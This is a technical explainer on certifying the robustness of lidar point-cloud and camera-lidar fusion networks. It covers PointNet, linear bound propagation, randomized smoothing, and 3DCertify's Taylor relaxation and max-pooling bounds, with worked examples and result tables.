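# Certifying lidar point-cloud and camera-lidar fusion networks

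## Point clouds, lidar networks and what a certificate says

Lidar measures distance with laser light. Self-driving cars and robots use it to locate objects around them, and neural networks turn the measurements, often together with camera images, into labels and boxes for objects such as cars and pedestrians. Shifting the measured points slightly or turning the object a little may be enough to change the label. Researchers have proposed defences, but others have broken many of them with stronger attacks.

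Certification avoids this contest by aiming to prove that no input within stated limits changes the network's prediction, rather than trying attacks one at a time. Researchers first developed such proofs for image classifiers. *Robustness Certification for Point Cloud Models* (Lorenz, Ruoss and colleagues, 2021) introduced one of the first systems for certifying networks that process 3D points.

### From laser pulses to points

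A typical automotive lidar fires laser pulses while its head spins, times each reflection and converts the time into a distance. The distance and the direction of the pulse give a position (x, y, z), and most scanners store the strength of the reflection as a fourth number. The reflections from one full turn, called a sweep, form a point cloud, which is an unordered set of 3D points.

*Vision meets Robotics*, by Geiger, Lenz and colleagues, describes the scanner used to record KITTI, a widely used driving dataset. The scanner has 64 laser beams spanning 26.8 degrees vertically, rotates ten times a second, has a range of 120 metres and collects about 1.3 million points a second. A sweep holds about 120,000 points on average, but the number varies because pulses sent into open sky produce no return.

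Images from one camera are grids with the same number of pixels, and each pixel has fixed neighbours. A point cloud has no such structure. The same n points can be listed in n! orders that all describe the same scene, and finding a point's neighbours takes a search.

Density also falls with distance, because the beams fan out from one spot. In KITTI, 130,000 points per turn shared among 64 beams gives roughly one point every 0.18 degrees horizontally, and the beams are about 0.42 degrees apart vertically. At that spacing, the back of a car 1.8 metres wide and 1.5 metres high gets about 1,200 points at 10 metres and fewer than 50 at 50 metres. These estimates are consistent with *Unsupervised LiDAR-Based Multi-UAV Detection and Tracking Under Extreme Sparsity* (2026), which reports dozens to hundreds of points per target in automotive datasets. The scanner also records only the side of the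 car that faces it.

### PointNet, voxel detectors and fusion networks

Most of the proofs about point clouds concern PointNet, which Qi, Su and colleagues (2016) designed to read raw points without first sorting them into a grid. It works in three stages. A small network h processes every point separately, with the same weights each time, and turns its three coordinates into 1,024 numbers called features. Global max pooling then keeps, for each feature, the largest value over all the points. A final classifier g turns the 1,024 pooled values into one score per class. In symbols,

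f(P) = g( max over j of h(pⱼ) ).

The design takes a maximum over the points, so it accepts any number of them and their order does not affect the output. The full version also contains T-Nets, which make proofs harder. A T-Net predicts a matrix and multiplies the points or features by it.

Max pooling matters for certification because it can make a network's output depend on only some of the points. Suppose one feature takes the values 0.2, 0.9 and 0.4 at three points. The pooled value is 0.9, and removing the other two points would not change it. Qi and colleagues proved that the output depends on at most as many points as there are pooled features, and they call these the critical points. The number can be far smaller in practice. In *Synthetic LiDAR Data Generation and Deterministic Downsampling for Point Cloud Classification*, Meyer and Reitmann (2026) trained a filter that uses the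 same pooling principle, and it kept only 40 to 60 distinct points out of 1,024.

This explains why PointNet looks robust in ordinary tests. When Qi and colleagues deleted half the points at random, accuracy fell by only 3.8 percentage points. But a certificate has to hold for the worst choice of deleted points, and random deletion is weak evidence of how the network would handle an attacker who targets the critical ones.

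The basic PointNet labels a single object already cut out of the scene. A car needs a detector, which also finds the objects. Voxel detectors divide space into small boxes (voxels) or vertical columns (pillars), compute features for the points in each cell, and run a convolutional network over the grid, much as an image network runs over pixels. They output a list of 3D boxes, each with a class and a confidence score. Older designs build a dense top-down map of the scene, propose candidate boxes on it and often refine them in a second step. Newer ones predict boxes directly from the sparse 3D features, and *Shape-Prior-Based Point Cloud Completion for Single-Stage Fully Sparse 3D Object Detection* (2026) calls these fully sparse detectors the mainstream solution.

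A camera-lidar fusion network takes camera images as well as the point cloud. Multiplying a lidar point's coordinates by the sensors' calibration matrices gives the pixel on which that point lands, so the network can attach image information to the point. *Point Virtual Transformer* (2026) reviews several fusion designs. PointPainting labels the image first and copies each pixel's label to the matching lidar points, while MVX-Net combines image features with the points at the voxel level. Other designs use the image to generate extra "virtual" points where lidar returns are sparse, which takes more computation and adds some noise. Still others detect objects separately from each sensor's data and combine only the detections.

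### The definition of a certificate

Write N for the network, x for an input and S(x) for the perturbation set, meaning all the disturbed versions of x that the proof should cover. A certificate is a proof of the statement

for all x′ in S(x): the output N(x′) has property φ.

For a classifier, φ is usually "class c has the highest score". This holds throughout S(x) if the score of c minus the score of each other class stays above zero there. For a detector, φ might require that the predicted box overlap the true one with an IoU (shared volume divided by the volume of the union) above some threshold. S(x) normally contains infinitely many inputs, so nobody can check φ by running the network on each one.

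A method is sound if it never certifies a false property. Soundness always depends on assumptions, some of them easy to miss. Albarghouthi's textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) points out that the usual proofs treat network values as real numbers, although computers round them, and cites work showing that a network verified in exact arithmetic may not be robust at the bit level. Even "deterministic" certificates, which hold with certainty, do so only under assumptions of this kind.

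A more basic limit is that a certificate by itself guarantees only that the answer stays constant, and a constant answer can be wrong. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the example of a classifier that returns the same class, with the same probability of 0.75, for every possible input. It would be certified everywhere but useless. They also stress that an input can be certified after an attacker has already altered it. Experimenters get around this by using test data with known true labels and reporting certified accuracy, which is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and for which the proof succeeds.

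Lorenz and colleagues report certified objects as a percentage of correctly classified objects, rather than of all objects. If a network classifies 80% of objects correctly and the proof succeeds for 90% of those, they would report 90%, while the certified accuracy is 72%.

### Perturbation sets

Three families of perturbation set cover most of the work on point clouds.

In the simplest perturbation model, every point may move by at most ε, independently of the others. Lorenz and colleagues let each coordinate of each point change by up to ε, so each point can move anywhere within a small box. For objects scaled to fit a sphere of radius 1, ε = 0.01 is 1% of the radius. Other methods limit the distance each point travels, or the combined movement of the whole cloud. The same ε therefore allows different changes under different methods.

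Rotation by a bounded angle moves all the points together. Turning a point about the vertical axis by an angle θ gives

(x cos θ − y sin θ, x sin θ + y cos θ, z),

and the perturbation set contains the clouds for every θ between, say, −60 and +60 degrees. Only one number varies, but the points travel far. A point at distance 1 from the axis has moved 0.01 after about 0.6 degrees and a full unit after 60 degrees. A box wide enough to contain that turn would let every point wander across the whole object, so no useful certificate for independent shifts also covers large rotations. Rotation needs methods of its own.

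The remaining family of perturbations deletes, adds or replaces at most t points, with no limit on where the new points lie. Deletion models lost returns or a partly hidden object, and addition models spurious returns. Checking every case is impractical even for deletion, where the number of cases is finite, because there are more than 10²³ ways to remove 10 points from a cloud of 1,024.

### Bound propagation

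The first of the two main families of methods tracks the whole set of perturbed inputs through the network. It encloses the set in a simple shape, computes for each layer a shape that contains every value the layer can produce from those inputs, and checks that every output in the final shape has the desired property.

A single neuron is enough to show how this works and how it goes wrong. Most of these networks use the ReLU, y = max(0, z), which passes positive numbers on and replaces negative ones by zero. Let the input z range over [−1, 1]. Suppose that the next layer receives both y and z and computes

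o = y − z + 0.2,

and that the network keeps its label as long as o is positive. It always is. If z is positive then y = z and o is exactly 0.2, and if z is negative o is larger still.

Interval arithmetic, the form of bound propagation that needs the least computation, keeps a lower and an upper limit for each quantity. The ReLU output y lies in [0, 1], and −z lies in [−1, 1]. Adding the limits and the constant gives o in [−0.8, 2.2]. The lower limit is negative, so the proof fails. But o = −0.8 would require y = 0 and z = 1, which is impossible because y equals 1 when z does. The limit is too low because interval arithmetic tracks the range of each quantity but not the relation between them. In a simpler example from Albarghouthi's book, a network adds x to −x and so always outputs zero, but interval arithmetic returns [−1, 1] for x in [0, 1].

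A linear relaxation preserves part of the relation by enclosing the ReLU between two straight lines. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, give the lines for an input between l < 0 and u > 0:

a·z ≤ y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any a between 0 and 1.

With l = −1 and u = 1, the upper line is 0.5z + 0.5. For the lower line, Zhang and colleagues take a = 1 when u ≥ |l| and a = 0 otherwise, which minimises the gap between the line and the ReLU. Here a = 1, so y ≥ z. Substituting this into the formula for o gives o ≥ z − z + 0.2 = 0.2, and the proof succeeds. The upper line gives o ≤ 0.7 − 0.5z, which is at most 1.2. Both limits are exact here. Choosing a = 0 is also sound, but it gives o ≥ −z + 0.2, which can be as low as −0.8, so the proof fails again.

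CROWN, a method by Zhang and colleagues, encloses each score of a full network between two linear functions of the input. It finds these functions by working backwards from the output to the input, substituting the lines that bound each neuron's activation. A closed formula then gives the lower function's minimum and the upper function's maximum over the perturbation set. In 2018, this took about a minute on one processor core for a network of over 10,000 neurons.

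So a failed proof does not establish that an error exists. The perturbation set may contain a harmful input, or the limits may be too loose, as in the interval calculation above. Exact methods can determine which is the case, but the problem they solve is NP-hard. According to Albarghouthi's book, they could handle networks of around a hundred thousand ReLUs as of 2021. Lorenz and colleagues judged point-cloud models too complex for them. PointNet's global max pooling is a further difficulty because it takes a maximum over hundreds or thousands of values at once and needs its own relaxation.

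### Randomized smoothing

The other family changes the network to make it certifiable. Take any classifier f, which here is called the base network. The smoothed network g answers a query x by adding random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every coordinate, over and over, and returning the class that f gives most often. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far the input can then move without changing the answer. If f returns the top class with probability at least pA under the noise, and every other class with probability at most pB, the answer of g is constant within the radius

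R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The idea behind the proof is that a small shift of x moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the share of copies that land in each class can change only by a limited amount. Cohen and colleagues also showed that nobody can certify a larger radius from pA and pB alone.

With σ = 0.1, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the radius is R = 0.05 × 2.56 = 0.128, since Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) about −1.28. This radius is a Euclidean length over the coordinates of all the points together. A single point may move by 0.128 if the others stay fixed, but if all 1,024 points of a cloud move equally far, each may move by only 0.128/√1024 = 0.004.

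Nobody can compute pA exactly for a neural network, so the method estimates it from samples, which makes the certificate probabilistic. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per input and allowed a failure probability of 0.1%. Certifying each image from ImageNet, a large photo collection, took 110 seconds. The largest radius the method can certify grows slowly with the number of samples. Even if every copy gets the same class, certifying a radius of 4σ at the same confidence takes about 100,000 copies.

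The theorem covers the smoothed network g, not the base network f. The base network could misclassify x and a tiny region around it but classify nearly all the noisy copies correctly, in which case g would be correct at x with a large certified radius. Getting the guarantee therefore requires deploying g, which evaluates f many times per prediction. With 100 noisy copies per prediction, Cohen and colleagues' smoothed ImageNet network declined to answer 12% of the time because the vote was too close. The base network usually also needs training on noisy data.

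In return, the smoothing theorem assumes nothing about how the network f works inside, which makes smoothing attractive for large detectors with components that are hard to relax. Bound propagation needs a relaxation for every operation in the network, and it takes more time and memory as the network grows. Different noise suits different perturbation sets, such as random angles for rotations and random subsets of the points for deletions. For numerical outputs, such as the position of a box, a median can replace the majority vote.

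### The test data

Five sources of data recur in the experiments.

- ModelNet40 holds 12,311 CAD models of objects in 40 categories, from airplanes to flower pots. Experimenters usually sample 1,024 points evenly from each surface and scale the result to a unit sphere.
- ShapeNet-Part holds 16,881 shapes in 16 categories, also CAD objects, with labels for parts such as chair legs.
- ScanObjectNN holds scans of real indoor objects, with background clutter and missing surfaces.
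- KITTI holds real driving scenes recorded in and around Karlsruhe in 2011, with lidar, camera images and labelled 3D boxes.
- CARLA is a driving simulator. It generates artificial street scenes with matching camera images and lidar, and the experimenter can turn or move a car by an exact amount.

Lidar data differs greatly from CAD objects. Meyer and Reitmann trained PointNet on ModelNet40 and measured 91% accuracy on its test objects. When they scanned the ModelNet40 shapes from four sides with a simulated rotating automotive lidar, the same network classified only 2% of the scans correctly, no better than guessing among 40 classes. The scans were still recognisable, since a PointNet trained on them reached 67%. However, they lack points in places where the CAD clouds have them, and their density is uneven. A certificate that lets each point of a ModelNet40 chair move by 0.01 therefore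 allows far too small a change to cover a lidar scan of the same chair.

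## Enclosing every rotated or deformed point cloud

3DCertify, a system by Lorenz and colleagues, first encloses every point cloud that a rotation or other deformation can produce from the original. It then passes this enclosure to a network verifier, which tries to prove that the label stays the same throughout.

### Why boxes around the points fail

Suppose a model aircraft has wing tips at (1, 0, 0) and (−1, 0, 0) and is rotated about the vertical axis by an angle θ of up to 20 degrees either way. The tips' y coordinates are sin θ and −sin θ, so when one tip moves forward, the other moves back by the same amount, at most about 0.34. A box bounds each coordinate separately, so it gives both tips the y range [−0.34, 0.34] and includes an aircraft with both wings swept forward. If the network mislabels that aircraft, the proof fails even though no rotation produces that shape.

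3DCertify instead bounds each coordinate by linear functions of the angle. With θ in radians, the method gives the two tips the limits

θ − 0.021 ≤ y₁ ≤ θ + 0.021 and −θ − 0.021 ≤ y₂ ≤ −θ + 0.021.

The same θ appears in both, so the sum y₁ + y₂, which is zero for every true rotation, now stays within ±0.042, compared with ±0.68 for the boxes.

Linear limits also suit the verifier. 3DCertify mostly uses DeepPoly, an existing tool that substitutes linear bounds backwards as CROWN does. Linear limits let it continue the substitution one step further, from the coordinates to the angle. For a cloud of 64 points, this replaces 192 coordinates with one unknown.

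### The Taylor relaxation

Let f(θ) be one coordinate of one point, with θ between l and u, and let t be the middle of that range. If f is twice continuously differentiable, Taylor's theorem gives

f(θ) = f(t) + (θ − t) f′(t) + R, where R = ½ (θ − t)² f″(ξ)

for some angle ξ between t and θ. The first two terms are the tangent line at t, and the remainder R holds all the curvature. The value of ξ is unknown, but it must lie between l and u. 3DCertify therefore puts the whole range [l, u] in place of both θ and ξ and evaluates R with interval arithmetic. This yields constants L and U with L ≤ R ≤ U, and hence two parallel lines around the coordinate:

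f(t) + (θ − t) f′(t) + L ≤ f(θ) ≤ f(t) + (θ − t) f′(t) + U.

Interval arithmetic never underestimates the range of R, though it may overestimate it, so the lines are sound. Computing them takes a few evaluations of known formulas and no search. Lorenz and colleagues call this variant of their method Taylor3D.

For a rotation about the z-axis with t = 0, the formulas are

new x = x − yθ + ½(−x cos ξ + y sin ξ) θ²

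new y = y + xθ + ½(−x sin ξ − y cos ξ) θ²

and z does not change. Lorenz and colleagues work through the point (1, 1, 1) for angles between −90 and +90 degrees, which is ±π/2 in radians. Over that range −cos ξ lies in [−1, 0] and sin ξ in [−1, 1], so their sum lies in [−2, 1]. The factor θ² lies in [0, π²/4]. Multiplying and halving puts the remainder of x in [−π²/4, π²/8], or about [−2.47, 1.23]. The remainder of y has the same limits.

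These limits are very loose. At +90 degrees the true x coordinate is −1, but the two lines allow anything from −3.04 to 0.66, and the gap between them is 3.70 at every angle. Plain interval arithmetic puts the new x in [−1, 2], which is only 3 wide, so over a half-turn range of angles the linear bounds on this coordinate are further apart than the interval bounds they were meant to improve on.

### Splitting the range

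In the same calculation for ±1 degree, or ±0.01745 radians, θ² is at most 0.000305. Over such a short range, cos ξ is almost 1 and sin ξ is almost 0, so the bracket in the x formula lies between −1.017 and −0.982. The remainder is then between −0.000155 and 0. The box for the same coordinate is about 0.035 wide, more than 200 times the width of the band.

The range of angles is 90 times smaller, and the band is about 24,000 times narrower. The squared term in the remainder accounts for a factor of 90², or 8,100. The other factor of about 3 comes from interval arithmetic, which overestimates less when cosine and sine barely vary.

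To cover rotations of ±60 degrees, 3DCertify splits the range into 60 pieces of 2 degrees, expands each coordinate around the middle of each piece and runs the verifier on every piece. Neighbouring pieces share an endpoint, so if the proof succeeds on all 60, it holds for the whole range. Short pieces help inside the network because fewer ReLUs can switch between their two branches.

The number of verifier runs grows quickly with the number of rotation angles. Rotation by ±5 degrees about all three axes needs five pieces per axis, or 5³ = 125 combinations. Covering ±60 degrees with pieces of the same size would take 60³ = 216,000 verifier runs per object.

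### Compositions and the DeepG alternative

Lorenz and colleagues cover three more deformations. Shearing moves each point (x, y, z) to (x + θ₁z, y + θ₂z, z), a sideways shift proportional to its height. Twisting rotates each point about the vertical axis by an angle θz, so the top turns relative to the bottom. Tapering scales x and y by a factor that depends on height.

The same recipe covers sequences of these, such as a rotation followed by a taper and then a twist. Chaining twice continuously differentiable functions gives another such function, and the chain rule supplies its derivatives. With several parameters the remainder becomes a sum over all pairs of them:

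R = ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ (θᵢ − tᵢ)(θⱼ − tⱼ) ∂²f/∂θᵢ∂θⱼ(ξ).

The extra terms make the limits looser, but the calculation still takes only milliseconds.

DeepG, an alternative from image certification, needs more computation. Balunovic, Baader and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*. It looks for the best lines instead of taking the tangent. *Certified geometric robustness* (2026) breaks the procedure into three steps. DeepG first samples some angles and uses linear programming to fit one line that stays below the pixel value at all of them and another that stays above. Because these lines may not bound the value between samples, DeepG then computes a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the value can change with the angle, and uses it to find a margin. Finally, it moves the lines outwards by this margin, which makes them sound for every angle in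 the range.

Lorenz and colleagues built DeepG3D, a 3D version of DeepG, by replacing pixel values with point coordinates and supplying the derivatives of the 3D transformations. With enough samples and a small enough tolerance, its linear bounds approach the tightest possible ones. However, it solves an optimisation problem for every coordinate of every point, and the computation can grow exponentially with the number of transformation parameters.

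The Taylor shortcut works for point clouds because their coordinates vary smoothly with the angle. A rotated image has to be resampled onto the pixel grid, and with the usual interpolation, each pixel's value has kinks as the angle changes. The second derivative does not exist at those kinks.

### How much rotation 3DCertify can certify

Lorenz and colleagues tested both variants on 100 randomly chosen ModelNet40 objects, using a PointNet without T-Nets and clouds of only 64 points. They compared the variants with plain intervals and with a refined interval method, adapted from image certification, that uses 15,625 implicit splits. The table gives the share of correctly classified objects that each method certified. The 2-degree splits determine the number of pieces.

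| Rotation axes | Range | Pieces | Intervals | Refined intervals | Taylor3D | DeepG3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| z | ±20° | 20 | 70.7% | 84.8% | 96.7% | 96.7% |
| z | ±60° | 60 | 54.3% | 80.4% | 95.7% | 95.7% |
| z and x | ±5° | 25 | 6.5% | 10.9% | 89.1% | 89.1% |
| z and x | ±10° | 100 | 3.3% | 4.3% | 73.9% | 73.9% |
| z, y and x | ±2° | 8 | 1.1% | 1.1% | 69.6% | 72.8% |
| z, y and x | ±5° | 125 | 0.0% | 1.1% | 58.7% | 58.7% |

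All these percentages are whole multiples of 1/92, so the network evidently classified 92 of the 100 objects correctly. The headline figure of 95.7% is then 88 of those 92 objects, and the certified accuracy over all 100 is 88%. With so few objects, these figures are uncertain by several percentage points.

Linear bounds matter most when the object tilts. Even plain intervals certify half the objects when the rotation is only about the vertical axis, but they certify almost none when it is about two or three axes.

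Enlarging the range of rotations about the vertical axis barely reduces the number of objects certified when the larger range is split. DeepPoly certified 97.8% of the objects for ±1 degree without splitting, and only two fewer objects for ±60 degrees with splitting. One likely reason is that the data preparation rotates each object by a random angle about that axis, so the training data include chairs facing every direction but few tilted ones.

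The result does not depend on DeepPoly in particular. Lorenz and colleagues repeated the ±1 degree test with LiRPA, another verifier based on linear relaxations, and certified 95.7%.

Nobody knows how many of the uncertified objects the network would get wrong under three-axis rotation. Lorenz and colleagues cite an attack by Zhao and colleagues that succeeded 95% of the time with angles as small as ±2.81 degrees. No sound method could certify most objects at ±5 degrees on a network that vulnerable, so the 58.7% certified at that range must come from a more robust network, and the figure should not be assumed to hold for other point-cloud networks.

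### Deformations, speed and part labels

Another set of runs compares Taylor3D and DeepG3D on deformations, apparently without splitting. In these runs, the certified share for three-axis rotation is only 8.7% at ±1.5 degrees, compared with about 70% at ±2 degrees in the earlier runs. These results would be inconsistent if both sets of runs had used 2-degree pieces. The paper does not give a unit for the twist ranges, but it is presumably degrees per unit of height.

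| Deformation | Range (±) | Certified, Taylor3D | Certified, DeepG3D | Time, Taylor3D | Time, DeepG3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation, three axes | 1° | 73.9% | 73.9% | 8.9 ms | 391 ms |
| Rotation, three axes | 1.5° | 8.7% | 8.7% | 6.9 ms | 405 ms |
| Shear | 0.02 | 93.5% | 93.5% | 0.07 ms | 230 ms |
| Shear | 0.03 | 70.7% | 70.7% | 0.07 ms | 228 ms |
| Taper | 0.1 | 81.5% | 81.5% | 0.46 ms | 232 ms |
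| Taper | 0.2 | 28.3% | 28.3% | 0.47 ms | 232 ms |
| Twist | 10 | 76.1% | 76.1% | 0.70 ms | 209 ms |
| Twist | 20 | 23.9% | 23.9% | 0.64 ms | 211 ms |
| Rotation, then twist | 1°, 20 | 7.6% | 16.3% | 3.2 ms | 515 ms |
| Rotation, taper, twist | 1°, 0.1, 10 | 20.7% | 20.7% | 64 ms | 32,216 ms |
| Rotation, taper, twist | 1°, 0.2, 20 | 5.4% | 5.4% | 65 ms | 65,447 ms |

A sheared coordinate is already a linear function of the parameters, so its remainder is zero and the enclosure is exact. The certified share still falls from 93.5% to 70.7% when the shear grows from 0.02 to 0.03. That loss must come from the part of the proof that covers the network, or from real errors by the network. DeepG3D's tighter linear bounds also make no difference in most rows of the table, which again suggests that the enclosure seldom prevents certification. The clear exception is the large twist after a rotation,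 where DeepG3D certified 15 objects and Taylor3D certified 7.

The thousandfold speed-up comes from the last row, where both variants certified only 5 of 92 objects. The times cover only the enclosure. Lorenz and colleagues suggest that Taylor3D could serve real-time applications, but their supplement gives average verifier times of 56 to 119 seconds for one 64-point cloud rotated by ±3 degrees without splitting. If each of the 60 pieces takes that long and they run one after another, certifying ±60 degrees takes an hour or two per object.

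The same caution applies to the largest test, which used clouds of up to 300,000 real lidar points, more than two full KITTI sweeps. Taylor3D enclosed all z-rotations of the largest cloud in 0.104 seconds on one processor thread, while DeepG3D needed 1,502 seconds on 16 threads. The test shows that the enclosure step can handle clouds of automotive size, but it included no network and so certified no predictions. Larger clouds also make PointNet's global max pooling harder to bound.

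3DCertify can also certify part segmentation, in which the network labels every point with the part it belongs to. On 64-point ShapeNet-Part objects, with rotations split into 5-degree pieces, Taylor3D certified 96.5% of the correctly labelled points for z-rotations of ±5 degrees and 95.6% for ±10 degrees, compared with 44.1% and 32.2% for intervals. With 1,024 points per object, Taylor3D still certified 95.5% for ±5 degrees. These are percentages of points, so at 96.5%, a 64-point object with every point correctly labelled would have about two uncertified points on average.

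### Later deterministic verifiers

These results date from 2021, and as of December 2026 no later deterministic verifier appears to have improved on them for rotated point clouds. Most later work on PointNet went back to independent point shifts. *3DVerifier* (Mu, Ruan and colleagues, 2022) extended deterministic certificates to networks with T-Nets, but only for shifts. *Towards General Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Convolutional Neural Networks* (2024) builds on the 3DCertify code and could in principle handle 3D transformations, but its reported PointNet results are for shifts of up to 0.005. *Certified L2-Norm Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition in the Frequency Domain* (2025) limits the combined movement of all points and uses majority voting over parts of the cloud's frequency spectrum.

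*PCV* (Sarker, Ahmad and Dwyer, 2023) generates disturbed inputs for PointNet and measures how far PointNet's accuracy falls, so it provides no certificate, although it is called a verifier.

Newer work has improved geometric bounds for images. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (Batten, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) replaces the single line on each side with several joined pieces, and resolved up to 32% more cases than earlier methods on two sets of small images. *Certified geometric robustness* makes DeepG faster and its bounds tighter. Such bounds might carry over to point clouds, but the shear results suggest the gain could be modest. For larger deformations of point clouds, the main alternative is randomized smoothing, which *TPC* (2022) adapts to point clouds.

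### Turning a cloud is not turning a car

ModelNet40 clouds cover an object's whole surface, so rotating the stored points gives much the same cloud as sampling the rotated object. A lidar scan covers only the side facing the scanner, so rotating its points gives a different cloud from scanning the rotated object.

Suppose a scanner is directly behind a car that is 1.8 metres wide and 4.5 metres long, so every return comes from the car's back. Rotating the stored points by 60 degrees only changes the angle of the back panel. If the car itself turns by 60 degrees, its side takes up about 3.9 metres of the scanner's view and its back only 0.9 metres. Most of the new returns then come from the side, where the stored cloud has no points. A certificate for the rotated cloud therefore does not include this scan in its perturbation set.

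The Taylor relaxation cannot simply be extended to a turning car. As the car turns, a laser beam that hits its corner eventually misses it and hits the wall behind, so the measured point jumps by several metres. The point's position has no derivative at such a jump, so it lacks the continuous second derivative that the relaxation needs. In *COMMIT*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) certify detectors against a car turning in the CARLA simulator. They note that this transformation has no closed-form expression, and work instead from scans simulated at chosen angles.

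Rotation-invariant networks do not solve the problem either. Some describe a cloud only by quantities that rotation leaves unchanged, such as distances and angles between points, which would make a certificate against pure rotation almost automatic. In *Do We Still Need Rotation-Invariant Architectures?*, Chowdhury, Pratamasunu and Fukui (2026) tested ten networks against rotation, noise and self-occlusion, in which an object hides part of its own surface. They measured how much each network's internal description of an object drifted as the disturbance grew. Under rotation about the vertical axis, the drift on ModelNet40 was practically zero for the invariant network RIConv and 0.259 for PointNet. Under noise, RIConv drifted more than PointNet, by 0.447 compared with 0.143. Under self-occlusion, neither the invariant nor the standard networks had a consistent advantage.

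## Carrying bounds through PointNet

After enclosing the perturbed point clouds, 3DCertify's verifier carries that enclosure through every layer of the network. In PointNet, the bounds lose much of their precision at global max pooling. Lorenz and colleagues plotted the average distance between the upper and lower bounds after each layer, and the bounds start to spread far apart just after the pooling layer.

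### The layers before the pool

The classifier in their tests has five layers before the pool, which turn a point's three coordinates into 64, 64, 64, 128 and finally 1,024 features. Each layer computes weighted sums, rescales them by fixed factors and applies a ReLU. The sums and the rescaling are linear, so bounds pass through them without loss. Take a neuron in the first layer that computes w₁x + w₂y + w₃z + b. If each coordinate can shift by up to ε, the neuron's value can change by exactly

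ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + |w₃|)

in either direction. With weights 1, −2 and 0.5 and ε = 0.01, that is 0.035. Only the ReLUs need a relaxation, and only those whose input range includes zero.

PointNet processes each point separately until the pooling layer, so the verifier handles one small problem per point. Each point passes through 1,344 ReLUs, so a 64-point cloud involves about 86,000 and a 1,024-point cloud about 1.4 million.

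### Why pooling loses precision

For each feature, the verifier has to bound the maximum over all points, given only a range for each point's value. If one point's lower limit is above every other point's upper limit, that point always supplies the maximum, and the verifier loses no precision at this step. This should be rare in a dense cloud, because neighbouring points on a smooth surface have almost the same features, so their ranges overlap.

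When the ranges overlap, DeepPoly bounds the maximum y from below with y ≥ xⱼ, where xⱼ is the value with the highest lower limit. Any of the values would give a sound lower bound, since the maximum is at least as large as each of them. The upper bound is a constant, the largest upper limit of any value. It is also sound, but it doesn't depend on the points' coordinates or the rotation angle, so back-substitution has no shared terms to cancel when later layers subtract one pooled feature from another.

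Lorenz and colleagues illustrate this with two inputs, x₁ in [−1, 0.25] and x₂ in [0, 1]. Either can be the larger one. DeepPoly's bounds are

x₂ ≤ y ≤ 1.

3DCertify replaces the upper bound by

y ≤ 0.25 + 0.75x₂.

Checking this bound takes four comparisons, one at each corner of the box. The maximum of two numbers is a convex function, so a linear function that is at least as large as the maximum at the corners is at least as large everywhere inside the box. At the corners (−1, 0), (0.25, 0), (−1, 1) and (0.25, 1), the maximum is 0, 0.25, 1 and 1, and the new bound is 0.25, 0.25, 1 and 1.

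Suppose a later layer computes y − x₂, which is possible if another pooled feature equals x₂. The constant bound gives y − x₂ ≤ 1 − x₂, which can be as high as 1. The new bound gives y − x₂ ≤ 0.25 − 0.25x₂, which is at most 0.25. The true maximum is also 0.25, reached at x₁ = 0.25 and x₂ = 0.

To find such bounds, 3DCertify splits the problem into the case where x₁ is larger and the case where x₂ is larger. It then computes their convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains both. In the example, the hull has two sloping upper faces, 0.25 + 0.75x₂ and 0.2 + 0.2x₁ + x₂. Keeping both would slow down the rest of the proof, so 3DCertify keeps only the one with the lower peak over the box. It keeps the first face, because that face peaks at 1 and the second peaks at 1.25.

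### Pooling in groups

The computation needed for a convex hull grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so a hull over 1,024 points is infeasible. 3DCertify instead pools values in groups of up to ten, then pools the results. For 16 values, it takes the maximum of the first eight and of the last eight, then the maximum of those two. This doesn't change the network's output, because the maximum of the group maxima is the overall maximum. The bounds stay sound because each step is sound.

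With groups of eight, a cloud of 1,024 points needs 128 groups in the first round, then 16, then 2, then 1. That is 147 small maxima for each feature and about 150,000 for all 1,024 features, though a maximum needs no hull when one input is certain to be the largest.

In principle, grouping gives looser bounds than one hull over all the inputs. Lorenz and colleagues tried groups of 4, 8 and 12 on 64-point clouds rotated by ±3 degrees and certified 93.5% each time, although groups of 12 took about twice as long as groups of 4. Larger groups took more than three hours per cloud. The test suggests that small groups lose little precision at 64 points, but a larger cloud needs more rounds of pooling, and each round can loosen the bounds somewhat.

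### The fall with cloud size

Lorenz and colleagues then trained a separate network for each cloud size and certified rotations of ±3 degrees about the vertical axis without splitting the range. The table gives the share of correctly classified objects that were certified.

| Points | DeepPoly's constant bound | 3DCertify's hull bound |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 95.1% | 97.5% |
| 32 | 94.0% | 94.0% |
| 64 | 91.3% | 93.5% |
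| 128 | 72.2% | 81.1% |
| 256 | 51.1% | 66.7% |
| 512 | 39.3% | 49.4% |
| 1,024 | 28.1% | 37.1% |

The hull bound helps most at 256 points, where it adds 15.6 percentage points. Both columns use the same network, so at least that much of DeepPoly's loss at 256 points came from a loose bound rather than real errors. Even with the better bound, the certified share falls from 93.5% at 64 points to 37.1% at the usual 1,024. The results for rotations of up to ±60 degrees come from 64-point clouds, and this table gives no evidence that they would carry over to 1,024 points with the same amount of computation. Splitting the range would probably recover some of the loss, but each run would have to handle 16 times as many points as in the 64-point clouds.

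### Newer pooling bounds

Later bounds for max pooling need no convex hulls. MaxLin, from *Towards General Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Convolutional Neural Networks*, uses only the value xᵢ with the largest upper limit uᵢ, its lower limit lᵢ, and the second-largest upper limit uⱼ. Unless xᵢ is certain to be the maximum, the bound is

y ≤ uⱼ + (uᵢ − uⱼ)(xᵢ − lᵢ)/(uᵢ − lᵢ).

This is a straight line that rises from uⱼ at the lowest value of xᵢ to uᵢ at the highest. It never falls below xᵢ or uⱼ, and staying above uⱼ means it also bounds all the other values. In the two-input example it gives 0.25 + 0.75x₂, the same bound as 3DCertify. On image networks, MaxLin ran up to 5.13 times faster than 3DCertify and usually certified somewhat larger changes.

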